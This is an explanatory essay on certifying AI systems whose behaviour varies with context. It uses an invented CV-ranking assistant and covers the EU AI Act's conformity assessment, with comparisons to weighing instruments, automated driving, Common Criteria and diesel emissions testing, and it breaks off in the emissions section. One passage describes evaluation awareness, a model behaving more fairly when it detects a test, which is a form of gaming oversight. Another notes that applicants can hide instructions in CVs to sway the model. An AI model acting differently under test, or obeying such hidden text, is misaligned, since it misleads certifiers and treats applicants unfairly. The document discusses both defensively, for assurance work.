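# What regulators can legitimately certify about an AI model whose behaviour varies with context

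## What a certificate says, and how a model's behaviour varies

A certificate is a formal statement by an accountable body that a specified thing meets a specified requirement. Lifts, pressure cookers and heart valves come with one, or something like it, because the people who depend on them cannot run the tests themselves. Lawmakers often make such a statement a condition of sale. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this for some uses of artificial intelligence.

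Certification developed for manufactured goods, which behave much the same from unit to unit and day to day. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, are less consistent. The same model can pass a test in one setting and fail it in another, and its developer may replace it with a new version next month. A regulator therefore has to work out which statements about such a model any body can legitimately certify.

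The running example is an invented recruitment assistant. A software firm rents access to a general-purpose language model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' systems. The firm adds written instructions, a program that extracts the text from uploaded CVs, and a screen for recruiters. For each vacancy, the assistant scores and ranks every application. Recruiters read from the top of the list and may overrule the assistant. Under the AI Act, the firm is the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name, and an employer who uses the assistant is a deployer.

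The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an almost identical tool as high-risk, so the Act requires a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the specified requirements. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule its ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. The guidelines are not binding. The rules for such systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

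### The parts of a certificate

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, defines the terms used in certification. Any certificate involves an object, a requirement, some evidence, a body that attests, and a period of validity.

The object can be almost anything, including a product, process, set of data, person, claim or organisation. A requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated", and it can be detailed or general. For the recruitment assistant, "the score moves by no more than two points when only the applicant's name changes" and "the system treats applicants fairly" are both requirements, but only the first specifies what to test. The evidence comes from testing, inspection or audit. Somebody then reviews it and decides whether it shows that the object fulfils the requirement, and the body issues its statement. Repeated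 checks, called surveillance in the standard, keep the statement valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. Under the standard, the assurance does not by itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee, a point that readers of certificates tend to miss.

Only some of this appears on the certificate. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certificate to give the certifier's name and address, the date, the client, the scope, the expiry date if there is one, and anything else the scheme demands. The US Department of Agriculture reproduces this clause in a checklist. *Scope of certification*, on the website of the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines the scope as identifying the product, the scheme, and the standards with their publication dates. So the reader learns what was certified, against which requirements, by whom and for what period. The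 evidence stays in the certifier's files unless the scheme makes it public. In place of the evidence, the reader has a procedural safeguard, which is that the people who review it and make the decision must not have taken part in the evaluation.

A boiler certificate can reasonably leave out the evidence, since the dated standard fixes the tests and anyone can look them up. Leaving it out is harder to justify for a language model. Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, who work at the German national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but that there is no agreed threshold for calling a dataset biased or a model robust, and no standard test procedure for measuring either. Experience elsewhere suggests that this is the normal order of events. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023),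 a UK government series, drew on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and reported that certification was consistently among the last elements of governance to mature. Until the standards for AI arrive, readers of a certificate that omits the evidence cannot tell what "robust" meant when it was issued.

### Who attests, and to what

Under the standard, a statement issued by the provider is a declaration, and one issued by a third party is a certification. A third party is a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. The statement is still a declaration if an outside consultant does the work under the provider's control. An employer that tests the recruitment assistant before buying it is a second party, and the standard has no special term for a second party's statement.

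Audits and inspections provide evidence, but a report from either is not yet a certificate. An inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms, relying partly on professional judgement. For example, an engineer might read the assistant's instructions and technical file. An auditor gathers information and evaluates how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. These very often concern how an organisation runs itself, such as whether the firm logs complaints and retests after an update. Testing, the third source of evidence, determines a characteristic by a fixed procedure, such as feeding the assistant a thousand CVs and counting the outcomes.

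An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. In the EU, a national body does this. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system. The accreditor never examines the recruitment assistant, but its name may still appear on the certificate. UKAS, the British accreditor, requires its symbol or a reference to its accreditation on every certificate that the accreditation covers. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a second opinion on the product.

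Kuch and Kirmes match these activities to the parts of an AI system. An organisation gets an audit, a dataset gets inspection or testing, and a model gets inspection, testing or validation (a check that a claim about a future use is plausible). In their table, only the complete system gets product certification. They also hold that assessors can reach complex models such as deep neural networks only indirectly, through the management of the organisation and through monitoring, so that a certificate for the management system is "the only trust anchor available". That seems too strong, because anyone can give CVs to a model and count the results without understanding how it works inside, as several studies below did. But they are right about what is on offer today, so the certificate that the firm can most readily obtain covers its own organisation, not the ranking that an applicant cares about.

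### Model, configuration and system

"The AI" in a certificate could mean the model, the configuration or the deployed system. The model is the trained network that the firm rents. Models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further components, such as a user interface, according to Recital 97 of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in its published answers to questions. The configuration is the model version together with its instructions, tools, memory and settings. The deployed system is that configuration inside the rest of the software, as used by a particular employer.

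European law mostly attaches its high-risk duties to the system and its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states. In the general part of its draft guidelines, the European Commission notes that the legal definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A provider cannot narrow what these duties cover by splitting a system into components. If the recruitment assistant used one AI component to read CVs and another to score them, the Commission would treat them as a single system wherever their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals.

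Applicants never encounter the bare model, only the whole system an employer uses, so the whole system is the right thing to test. But the results of a test at one employer may not apply to the next, which may have written different instructions.

### Four ways behaviour varies

*With inputs and users.* Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-style polish, and one with text-extraction errors. An automatic check removed five of the 510 CVs for breaking its rules on keeping the evidence the same. Six small open models scored each remaining CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores for each pair of candidates. In pairs where one candidate was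 designed to be stronger, the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored that candidate higher 78.1% of the time. Yet 29.6% of its comparisons changed when the CVs were switched from the original form to another, and the other models' rates ranged from 28.5% to 45.6% in the main results.

Some of these changes are only ties made or broken, since a comparison can also end in a tie, and a change can correct a mistake. Larger models may do better. Averaging is a harder problem for a certifier. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and Xiao report rates of 47.2% for damaged layout, 40.4% for AI polish, 38.0% for paragraphs and 25.2% for added words. The model's overall rate of 37.7% is the mean of the four. It would hold for a real employer only if the four forms turned up equally often, which is just one possible context mix (the share of use that falls in each context).

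A requirement such as "ranks applicants consistently" is neither true nor false of a model until somebody states which inputs it covers, in what proportions, and how often the model may fail. Consistency would also not be enough. Two old keyword-matching methods in the same study changed only 4% and 5.2% of their comparisons, but they put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

A model's behaviour can vary with its configuration. An earlier finding was that a simple instruction against bias removes demographic gaps in controlled tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details that any real employer would supply: a company name, a description of its culture from a public careers page, and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Race and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates then appeared, in leading commercial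 models as well as open ones. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which covered 18 models, asking the model to give a rationale for its choice, as a provider might well do for transparency, tended to increase bias, though the effect differed from model to model.

If one sentence in the instructions can create a gap between groups, the product's name and version number do not identify what the certifier tested.

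A model's behaviour can change over time because developers keep training it after its first, general training. This later stage, known as post-training, changes how the model judges people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that age bias shifted consistently in one direction, by 0.075 points on a ten-point rating of applicants. The shift is small, and post-training is a bigger step than a routine update, since no vendor would sell a recruitment tool built on a model without it. But the result shows that further training can change a bias. Isolating such a shift requires a test that changes only the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used roughly this design, running the same prompt and the same set of applications on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. A certifier could do the same with successive versions of a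 single product.

The inputs also change, even when the model does not. As more applicants polish their CVs with AI, the mix of contexts drifts away from the one in the test. This matters for the certificate's period of validity, because an expiry date three years away assumes that neither the model nor its users will change much before then.

A model's behaviour can vary with whether it thinks it is being tested. Suppose the certifier checks the recruitment assistant with pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Real employers hardly ever receive such pairs, so a model might notice the test and rank candidates more evenly than it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently. Current models have this ability to a degree that matters for certification, and a later section weighs the evidence.

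Unlike the other three, it undermines the evidence itself. A certifier worried about unusual CVs, other configurations or later versions can test those, but running more tests that the model recognises only adds to the count of good results.

### What "legitimately" will mean

A body can legitimately certify a claim about an AI model if the law empowers it to make the claim, the evidence supports the claim, and readers will take the claim to mean what the evidence shows.

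Standing to certify and adequate evidence don't always go together. A university laboratory might have the best data in Europe on the recruitment assistant but no standing to issue a certificate under the AI Act. A notified body, which an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments, has standing within its designation, but one set of tidy English CVs is still not evidence about applicants who write in Polish. Almost anyone can issue a private certificate outside the Act, so the legitimacy of those certificates depends mainly on the evidence behind them and how readers understand them.

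Certifiers have long had rules against misleading readers. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, quotes the rule that there must be "no ambiguity" about what a management-system certificate covers and which body issued it. For products, a clause in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) requires the certifier to act when a client uses a certificate misleadingly. Suppose the firm behind the assistant passes a sound audit of its management system by a properly accredited body, then advertises "certified fair AI" to employers. An employer will read the phrase as a finding about the rankings, which nobody tested.

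## What an EU AI Act conformity assessment attests

The AI Act's conformity assessment for the recruitment assistant ends with a declaration by the firm that sells the assistant. No outside body has to examine the system beforehand, and no authority issues a certificate, so the resulting mark is not an official approval. Once the rules apply, the firm still may not sell the assistant in the EU without completing the assessment, and it is answerable for what it declares.

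The declaration is also limited in scope. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the assessment concerns only the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, whose substance is in Articles 9 to 15. The assessment does not cover whether the assistant finds good employees or whether a particular employer uses it lawfully.

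### The purpose the provider states

Every later step depends on what the firm says the assistant is for. The legal definition of intended purpose includes what the firm says in promotional and sales materials, as well as in the instructions for use and the technical documentation. If the manual limits the assistant to English-language applications for office jobs and a sales page offers it for every role in every language, the firm has described a much wider purpose than the one it tested. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so accuracy is judged against the same description.

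The assessment also takes account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Examples include a recruiter who rejects everyone below twentieth place unread, when the instructions say to read beyond the top of the list, and a manager who runs the staff list through the assistant to choose whom to dismiss. The firm has to warn of the risks of such misuse, but does not have to show that the assistant performs well when used in these ways.

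A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law already requires a third-party assessment. Or its use may appear in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes biometrics, education, law enforcement and employment. The recruitment assistant is high-risk because of that list. Systems that do not materially influence decisions are exempt, and a tool that only put CVs into a common layout might qualify. The firm classifies the system itself, under the supervision of the national market surveillance authority.

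The product route leaves out some AI in medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in device classes that would otherwise require one. AI in those devices therefore falls outside the high-risk category, so the absence of an AI Act assessment is not evidence that a system is low-risk.

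A provider might avoid naming a purpose by selling an office assistant "for all your business tasks". Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently limits its application or excludes those uses. This holds in particular where the high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs is for almost any current chatbot. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials, so a line in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

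This seems the right principle for certification in general, since a provider who claims that a system suits many uses ought to show that it conforms in all of them. The principle may have less effect in practice, because a vendor can avoid this burden by stating the exclusion consistently. An employer who then uses the office assistant to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act places the provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

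Normally the original vendor has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the vendor must provide documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system does not have to provide any of this. The employer could then have to assess the system without a right to the evidence it would need.

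Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The May text was also a draft for consultation, so a certifier should check the wording of any final version before relying on paragraph 12.

### What the system has to meet

Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers (Article 13), human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Articles 13 and 15 matter most for a system whose behaviour varies.

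*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle, but it sets no numerical threshold. *Recital 74* adds that the level must be appropriate in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not have to set them. So one provider could declare that its recruitment tool picks the stronger of two candidates 65% of the time, another could declare 90%, and both tools could conform.

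The firm does have to declare its accuracy levels and metrics, which Article 15 requires in the instructions for use. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists what else the instructions must include. They must give the system's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested it against and that a deployer can expect. They must also name any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels, and circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must give the system's performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data.

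These items suit a system like the recruitment assistant fairly well. Given Chen and Xiao's results on reformatted CVs, a provider would find it hard to justify omitting format from the circumstances that affect accuracy. An employer who reads the instructions would then know that a surge in AI-polished applications may disrupt the ranking.

Article 13 requires the provider to declare "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect accuracy, but "known or foreseeable" circumstances that may create risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the first phrase is read literally, a firm that never tested Polish applications would have nothing to declare about their accuracy, because it knows of no problem. A court might not accept that reading, and poor treatment of Polish speakers would probably count as a risk to fundamental rights anyway. Still, a certifier should ask what the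 provider looked for as well as what it found. The instructions are also meant for deployers, and Article 13 doesn't oblige the firm to show them to applicants.

The Act therefore deals with variation between contexts mainly through disclosure. An assistant that works well in English and badly in Polish can conform if the firm restricts the assistant's intended purpose to English. It might also conform without that restriction if the firm declares performance figures for both languages and can defend the lower one as appropriate.

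Performance by group is the hardest of these figures to obtain, because the firm needs applicants' ethnicity, disability or other sensitive data to calculate it. A new Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic data, will not do. It gives deployers a similar permission, which is useful because employers hold the real applications. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. This protects applicants, but it also seems to prevent an outside assessor from rerunning the bias test on the same records.

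The firm also depends on the company from which it rents the language model. The two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. What the firm can say about the model will depend a good deal on how well it negotiates this agreement.

### Who carries out the assessment

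The European Commission's text of *Article 43* assigns each kind of high-risk system to a procedure. Its third paragraph has since been amended, and the table reflects the change.

| System | Procedure | Outside body | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, law enforcement and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
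| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III) | Annex VI or Annex VII if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise Annex VII | Notified body, under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

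Harmonised standards are European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity once the EU cites them in its Official Journal. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute.

Internal control consists of three checks, according to the text of Annex VI on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the product after sale are consistent with that documentation. Annex VI does not require any particular test, and test results enter the assessment through the technical documentation, which the provider wrote.

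Under the 2026 amendments, a small or medium-sized firm may also fill in a simplified documentation form. The people who check the file are then colleagues of the people who wrote it, and the file may be short.

There is a case for letting providers assess their own systems. They know those systems better than anyone, skilled outside assessors are scarce, and many ordinary products reach the market the same way. Self-assessment works best where a standard fixes the test and the pass mark, because an authority can then repeat the test and catch a false declaration. Where a requirement uses an open term such as "appropriate", the provider chooses the threshold and also decides whether the system meets it.

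Market surveillance authorities can at least demand the file afterwards, and national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain it through them where their work requires it. An equality body handling a complaint from rejected applicants could therefore see test results that the applicants themselves cannot see.

Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of each AI system. The body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It may ask for more evidence or tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

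If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The name is fairly accurate, since the body must examine the documentation in every case but runs its own tests only under certain conditions. The certificate states the conclusions, any conditions for its validity and the data that identify the system. Together with its annexes, it must contain all information relevant to evaluating the system's conformity. That is more than the general standard for product certifiers requires of a certificate, and it would let a reader see which data and tests the result is based on. If the body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. After issuing one, it periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again.

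The recruitment firm cannot choose this treatment, even if it wants a stronger claim to show employers, because Article 43 prescribes internal control for employment uses. The 2026 amendments also added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The list has codes for AI in regulated products and for three kinds of biometric system (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition), but none for recruitment. It also has a code for generative AI, but that code only describes the technology and is used in combination with one of the others. A private certifier can still audit the assistant, but its certificate has no effect under Article 43.

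The Commission can extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to recruitment and the other uses that now fall under internal control, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Under the high-risk procedure, a public regulator assesses and certifies AI systems itself in only two cases. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The Commission is to be responsible for assessing systems before sale if they need a third-party assessment and fall under its AI Office, which mainly supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

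### The declaration and the CE marking

After the assessment, the firm must draw up a written, machine-readable EU declaration of conformity for the assistant. It must keep the declaration for ten years and give it to national authorities on request. The firm then adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the software digitally, and registers the assistant in an EU database before putting it on the market.

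The Act defines the CE marking as one by which "a provider indicates" that a system conforms to Section 2 and to any other EU product law that requires the marking. The provider always makes this claim, even when a notified body took part in the assessment. In that case, the notified body's identification number appears next to the letters "CE". The recruitment assistant's marking will have no such number.

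Jacobs and colleagues also warn providers that the marking gives them access to the market but does not protect them from product liability. In many cases, they add, completing the procedure does not justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

### Examining the system or the organisation

A conformity assessment procedure can cover the AI system, the organisation behind it, or both. Jacobs and three colleagues at the German accreditation body argue that it has to cover both. Some AI systems continue to learn in use, so their performance may degrade after the assessment. Others are black boxes, whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict from their construction. In either case, they argue, examining the product without assessing how the organisation works is "inconclusive", and how the provider deals with changed behaviour and unforeseen events becomes essential.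 They also want continuing surveillance, because it only becomes clear over time whether the provider follows its own procedures.

Calling test results "inconclusive" conflates two cases, systems that change and black boxes that stay the same. The word fits a system that changes, since a result from March is little evidence about a system that is different in June. The recruitment assistant is such a system even if it never learns from its users, because the model's developer may replace the underlying model. "Inconclusive" is too strong for a black box that stays the same, because a test can still count failures under the tested conditions. The test does not show what happens under other conditions. An audit of the organisation cannot fill that gap, since complaint procedures do not show whether the assistant marks down paragraphs and rewards bullet points.

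An accreditation body also has some interest in more work for the auditors it accredits, although the article carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The article's conclusion is still sound, because tests show how the system behaved and the audit gives some reason to expect that somebody will notice when it behaves differently.

They find that Annex VII largely suffices by this measure but Annex VI does not. Under Annex VI, the provider assesses its own quality management system only once, and no outside body monitors it.

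Their sharpest criticism concerned AI in regulated products. EU product law builds its assessment procedures from standard modules, lettered A to H, several of which do not include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. The original Article 43(3) added only the parts of Annex VII that deal with technical documentation and tests. A notified body could therefore examine an AI safety component without checking how the manufacturer would handle a change in its behaviour.

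In 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that would make the quality management assessment compulsory but delete the reference to documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would replace one weakness with its opposite, because under Module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, an assessor could approve the organisation without ever assessing the AI system.

The European Parliament and Council did not adopt that version. The final law dates from 8 July 2026, nine days before the article appeared in print, and its new Article 43(3) requires the assessment to cover both the requirements for the AI system and the provider's quality management system. The rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model still apply, and the rules on surveillance and periodic audits now apply as well. The preamble describes this as a technical correction, but the change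 is more significant than that.

A notified body still has to run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's. Where product law lets manufacturers do without a third party, they may still do so, but only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already work under product law may assess AI systems before receiving their own designation under the AI Act, if earlier checks covered certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

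The correction does not affect the recruitment assistant, which ranks job applicants, because Article 43(3) applies only to regulated products. An outside body may examine the AI in a lift and the manufacturer's procedures, then return for follow-up checks. The recruitment assistant's provider carries out both the examination and the follow-up itself.

### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in products. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They cited the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up the national authorities and the assessment framework.

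If the first unit of a system's type and model was already on the market on the relevant date, the system stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A firm that sells its first copy of the assistant in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, though the amending law does not address this case. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. For some time after December 2027, a recruitment tool may therefore lack a CE marking only because its design was on sale before the rules applied.

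The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards in a joint committee. They missed the original 2025 deadline, and in July 2026 lawmakers still described the standards as delayed. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it. Anyone who reads a claim of conformity with "the European AI standard" should check for that citation and its date.

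Existing international standards do not fill the gap. Some companies already advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. That certification does not show that any particular system meets Articles 9 to 15.

### What a provider can show without the standards

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify their own system in this situation. The system recognises facial emotions for an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's expression. They took their criteria from a catalogue by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only fairness and reliability, partly for lack of time.

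The first version sorted faces into four emotions and was right in 53.88% of cases. Its average confidence was about 27%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model was right more often than chance, but users could hardly tell from its confidence scores which answers to trust. A file that reported only accuracy would have left this out, and under internal control the provider decides which metrics go into the file. The training images also came without information on age, sex or ethnicity, so at first the researchers could not assess fairness at all.

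They rebuilt the model, added images and used software to label the faces by group. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above a minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. The accuracy figures before and after the rebuild come from different sets of images, so they are not directly comparable. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and the largest gap between ethnic groups was 7.85 percentage points. These group figures depend on how accurately the software labelled the faces. On blurred images, accuracy fell to 54.89%.

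For people aged 70 and over it was 45.61%.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue's criteria for both fairness and reliability. They disclosed the result for older people, explaining that they had found no further training images for that age group and did not consider older people the installation's main audience. They wrote that in other settings the provider would have to resolve the problem before certification.

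That is a defensible judgement about an art installation, but the same model with the same test results would fail for another use. Reporting the result without the purpose can therefore mislead people. The paper's abstract includes the phrase "comprehensive fairness across demographic groups", and a 75-year-old who read that on a certificate would believe something false.

Without harmonised standards, a provider can still report what it measured, on which data and for which groups, and can find and repair faults, as these researchers did. It cannot show that 60% was the right minimum or that a gap of 7.85 points is acceptable, because no recognised standard contains either number. Working through the catalogue gives no presumption of conformity and does not replace the procedure that the Act prescribes.

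Under Article 43, the provider of this system could not have used internal control. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in Annex III, and its provider must go to a notified body when neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist. The recruitment firm also lacks these standards, but it may declare conformity on its own.

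## How other products with variable performance are certified

Regulators already certify products whose performance, like a language model's, depends on where and how people use them. A scale drifts in the cold, and a diesel car emits more on a hill than on the flat. For both, regulators set the conditions under which a result must hold and the error they will accept under those conditions. This method has also failed, most visibly with diesel cars and French breast implants, and a certifier of the recruitment assistant can learn at least as much from those failures as from the successes.

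### Scales and meters

The maker of a measuring instrument declares its rated operating conditions, under which it has to measure accurately. For automatic weighing instruments, such as those that check packets on a production line, the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the manufacturer to specify the smallest and largest load, the electrical supply, and the mechanical and climatic conditions. The buyer receives these limits in the documents that come with the instrument.

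Within those conditions, the law sets a maximum permissible error. For ordinary scales, this limit grows with the load and depends on the scale's accuracy class, as the EU table reproduced by EU Monitor shows. A typical shop scale that reads in steps of 5 grams may be wrong by up to 2.5 grams for loads up to 2.5 kilograms, 5 grams for loads up to 10 kilograms and 7.5 grams above that. Once the scale is in use, the permitted errors double. Assessors test a specimen of the design at a handful of loads and temperatures, and somebody checks the individual scales before they go on sale. The certificate doesn't cover how the scale performs below the temperature range its maker declared, or whether a shopkeeper includes the wrapping in the weight.

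The directive allows a water meter an error of 5% at low flow and 2% at higher flow (3% if the water is warm), but it also forbids meters that exploit these tolerances or "systematically favour any party". A meter that always read 1.9% high would be within the permitted error and still break the rule. The recruitment assistant needs the same rule. If its certificate allowed a score to move by two points when only the applicant's name changed, the assistant could always mark down the same group by two points and still be within its tolerance.

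### Automated driving

No laboratory can reproduce every condition a self-driving car will meet, so regulators start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the driving system to work. The March 2026 draft of the UN rules, summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires the manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the traffic and other road users the system will meet.

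The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in two sets on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. The second, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

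Under both, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also has to show that it manages safety properly as an organisation. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

The tolerance for automated driving systems is much vaguer than the one for scales. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT, says that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its domain. Nobody has fixed a permitted number of crashes per million kilometres, and Sidley describes the draft's performance requirements as general and qualitative. The assessor must decide what a competent driver would have done, which is about as open a standard as the AI Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy. The UN group is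 trying to narrow the range of interpretations with a companion text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes this text as putting the legal wording in a table beside explanations and examples. Providers under the AI Act would benefit from something similar for Article 15.

An approval covers only the domain, and even there it is provisional. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the rules as "the definitive validation of this technology" and expects the true test to come from experience on the road.

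### IT security

Software has been hard to certify for decades because any large program accepts more inputs than anyone can test. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards, deals with this by defining exactly what the laboratory examined.

The developer first writes a security target, which identifies the product's version and settings, the threats it should resist, and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then studies the design, tests the security functions and tries to break in. There is no permitted error rate, and the product passes only if the laboratory finds no weakness that an attacker of a stated level of skill could exploit in the evaluated configuration. A government-backed scheme issues the certificate. Vendors like to advertise the evaluation assurance level,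 which measures how deeply the laboratory looked on a scale from 1 to 7, though many buyers take it for a grade of security.

The certificate does not cover other versions or settings or, strictly speaking, the product after its next security patch. It also does not cover anything its assumptions exclude, which can be a lot. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. Its security target followed a US government template that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aimed to stop casual or accidental attempts to breach security. This assumption fit some offices but not the internet, to which most buyers would soon connect their machines. Developers normally publish the security target, so anyone could read the assumptions, but few buyers would have done so.

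The recruitment firm could easily write a security target for its assistant, listing the model version, the written instructions, the program that extracts text from CVs, and the settings. The assumptions would need more care. The firm might assume that no applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV, for example in white text on a white background. Any applicant can do this in a minute, so the certifier should reject that assumption and test the assistant against hidden instructions.

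### The laboratory cycle for cars

Car emissions testing is the closest parallel to certifying language models, because cars passed their tests for years while performing quite differently on the road.

Until 2017, European authorities approved new cars on the basis of a laboratory test. A driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted about twenty minutes and covered 11 kilometres. The manufacturer declared the model's emissions, the laboratory measured them during the test, and the car had to stay within the legal limit. Under the Euro 6 standard, the limit for a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, is 80 milligrams per kilometre.

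Two laboratories can repeat a fixed test cycle and compare results, and a manufacturer cannot blame a failure on an unlucky route. But engineers know the schedule in advance and can tune a car to it, and the certificate does not cover any other driving. By 2016 the European Commission had concluded from its own research and outside data that recent cars emitted substantially more on the road than on the cycle, above all NOx from diesels. It gives this as a reason for change in the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016).

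### The measurements of 2014

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in ordinary driving. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers that travels with the car, and drove it over set routes in California that included motorway, city and hill driving. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

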